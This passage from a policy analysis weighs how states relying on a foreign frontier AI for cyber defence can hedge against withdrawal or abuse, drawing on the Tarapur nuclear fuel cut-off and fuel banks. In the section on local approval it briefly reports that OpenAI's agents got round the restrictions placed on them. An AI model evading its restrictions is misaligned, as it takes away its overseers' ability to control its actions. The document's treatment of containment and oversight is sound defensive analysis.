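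Defensive AI would be an attractive offer, but a state that gave up frontier AI in return would lose its own alternative. In the first example, the state loses 75 a year to attackers if it relies on that alternative, and 74 with the foreign agent, made up of 60 to attackers and 14 in other expected costs. Suppose it then promises to give up frontier AI and closes its own programme. After some years the alternative prevents only 15 percent of the loss instead of 25, and the cost of a withdrawal has risen from 40 to 120 because nothing at home can replace the agent. The yearly cost with the agent is now 82, made up of 60 in losses to attackers, 12 in expected withdrawal costs and 10 in other costs. This is more than the original 75, but the state keeps the agent because dropping it would mean losing 85 a year. The agent's advantage under the formula is larger after the programme has closed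 than before, because the agent now prevents 25 more in losses than the weakened alternative, against 22 in other costs. A government therefore has to make the comparison before it signs, using the alternative it would have kept.

The frontier power would have to add at least 7 a year in other benefits to make this bargain worthwhile. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes sharing resources, access and profits. Profits or computing power would be better compensation than more access, because the state could use them to reduce its dependence.

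Many states could not build a frontier model anyway, so they would seem to give up little by promising not to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. They also cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can build last year's model. A state could reasonably stay out of the race for the best model but refuse a promise that covered older models or the adaptation of open ones, because it would lose the fallback that makes withdrawal practical.

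Some states have accepted comparable terms. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the Emirates had also promised in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel, as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition.

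### The fuel for Tarapur

The nuclear trade has tested a long-term promise of supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for 30 years to the Tarapur power station in western India, and India agreed to use only American enriched uranium there. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records what P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, told parliament about what went wrong. Deliveries slowed after 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. The US Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 then required foreign buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection if they wanted fuel after September 1980.

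India refused, arguing that a later American law could not change an agreement already in force. President Carter overruled his nuclear regulator in June 1980 to approve two more shipments, but only one had arrived by the following April. When India asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supply, Washington replied formally that the agreement made one unnecessary, but informally let India know that further fuel would be hard to get.

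In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over supplying uranium fuel to India on the 1963 terms. France then asked for some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, a condition India had already refused when the Americans asked for it, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. France eventually supplied the fuel. As its arrangement neared an end, France indicated that it might extend it if India signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

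China and later Russia filled the gap, and the reactors never stopped for lack of fuel (Squassoni, *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*). But *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (World Nuclear News, 2009) reported that they had run at half power for many months because India could not buy uranium abroad.

India came through the cut-off fairly well because it had kept alternatives. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978) that only Tarapur needed enriched uranium, since India's other power stations had different designs. India also had some leverage. A senior American official warned Congress in 1980 that refusing to supply fuel might lead India to consider itself free of the agreement and extract plutonium from the used American fuel. The pressure did not bring India into the NPT, and in 2006 Congress waived the inspection requirement for India.

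The episode should make governments doubt any promise of permanent access. The 1963 agreement was between two governments and, in India's view, had the force of a treaty, but Congress still changed the terms. A contract with an AI company would be weaker. The replacement suppliers set similar conditions, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their policies, adopted the inspection requirement for all its members. India applied this lesson when it negotiated a new agreement with Washington. It asked for help in building a fuel reserve, a supply agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and American help in finding other suppliers if fuel was cut off.

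The parallel covers only withdrawal, because uranium can't be used to spy on a reactor or be controlled from abroad. Withdrawal would also be harder to survive with a hosted AI model than with uranium. French uranium works as well as American uranium, but few suppliers can match the best American models. Anthropic's customers also had no warning, whereas India had years. And stockpiled fuel keeps its value, while an old model becomes less effective as attackers improve.

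### What fuel banks could and could not guarantee

The American law that led to the Tarapur cut-off also called for an international fuel authority and a stockpile to reassure buyers. Squassoni notes that neither existed thirty years later. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved a fuel bank, according to the Arms Control Association (2015), and it opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. NucNet reported that donors, including the United States and the European Union, gave $150 million for it.

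A country can draw on the bank only if a disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. It must pay for restocking and, under the criteria published by the IAEA, have an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. No country had asked for the fuel by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The bank may have discouraged cut-offs, or the ordinary market may have worked, so the lack of requests does not show how well the bank would perform if a country needed it.

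India would not have qualified for the bank's fuel in 1980, because it refused the inspections the bank requires. A reserve of defensive AI, open only to states that met the frontier powers' conditions, would likewise fail the states most likely to be cut off. But one feature of the bank is worth copying. The IAEA says the bank does not affect a member's right to build its own fuel plants, so a country gets a backup supply without giving up the option of making its own fuel.

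### Several suppliers

Law firms advise companies to avoid depending on one American provider. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), written with the American firm Cravath, recommends contingency plans for critical operations. A second supplier helps against an export order only if it comes from a different home state. If each supplier has a 10 percent chance of being lost in a given year and the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 percent, and the expected cost of withdrawal in the first example falls from 4 to 0.4.

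But if both suppliers have deep access, either supplier's home state can abuse it. The expected loss from abuse then doubles from 10 to about 20, which is more than the protection is worth. The second supplier should therefore have no access until it is needed, and the state has to practise switching to it, or the backup will fail in an emergency. An open-weight model stored domestically is the obvious backup. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights and the computers to run them, because Washington has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models and a download site could be closed to some users.

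### An international operator

An international body could run a frontier model for its members, so that no single government controlled the service. The body would need the weights, and the provider would worry about theft and misuse as it would with any other recipient. The body would also need new versions, which the frontier power could block. A more modest version would work like the nuclear fuel bank, with the body holding the weights and releasing them only if a member lost its hosted service. The provider would have to replace the stored copy every few months to keep it useful.

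Small states might not trust the operator either. Britain and Canada worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes in discussing a joint AI project. An international body might also withdraw access as a punishment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a regime in which a state could lose access to shared computing power for serious violations. That would be fairer than being cut off by a letter from one government if the rules were public and the state could appeal, but the state would still be cut off.

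### Local approval of changes

A state could require one of its own engineers to approve every change the foreign AI proposes. Approval reduces the chance of sabotage but not of surveillance, and it slows the response. In the first example, halving the chance of abuse saves 5 a year, so approval is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces protection by less than five percentage points. Against an intruder who moves through a network in minutes, the delay might reduce it by more. Engineers who receive hundreds of requests a day will also start approving them without reading them.

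Approval requirements should depend on how much damage an action could do and how easily staff could reverse it. The agent might isolate an office laptop on its own, but an engineer would have to approve any change to a machine that controls a pump. The state's own systems should enforce the limit by refusing commands outside an approved list, because OpenAI's agents got round the restrictions on them in July 2026. Those systems should also record every command, so that investigators would not have to rely on the provider if something went wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise this kind of containment without owning a frontier model. It is the only guarantee proposed here that a recipient can put in place without anyone else's agreement.

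### Notice before withdrawal

A notice period gives the customer time to prepare for withdrawal but does not make withdrawal less likely. If 90 days' notice cut the loss from withdrawal from 40 to 15, the expected loss would fall by 2.5 in an average year of the first example and by almost 14 in a crisis year. A company can promise notice before it retires a model, changes its data rules or tightens its filters, but it cannot promise to disobey an order from its government to withdraw without notice.

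The government itself would have to give notice of an export order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group where officials could settle disputes over access before they led to a cut-off. That might help Europeans but would offer nothing to India or Kenya. The United States would also surely keep an exception for emergencies, and it regarded the June 2026 order as one.

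A promise to wind down existing services might be easier to obtain. Hospitals and power companies that already used a model for defence could keep it for a fixed period while the government blocked new customers and investigated. The United States gave Kaspersky's American customers a similar grace period.
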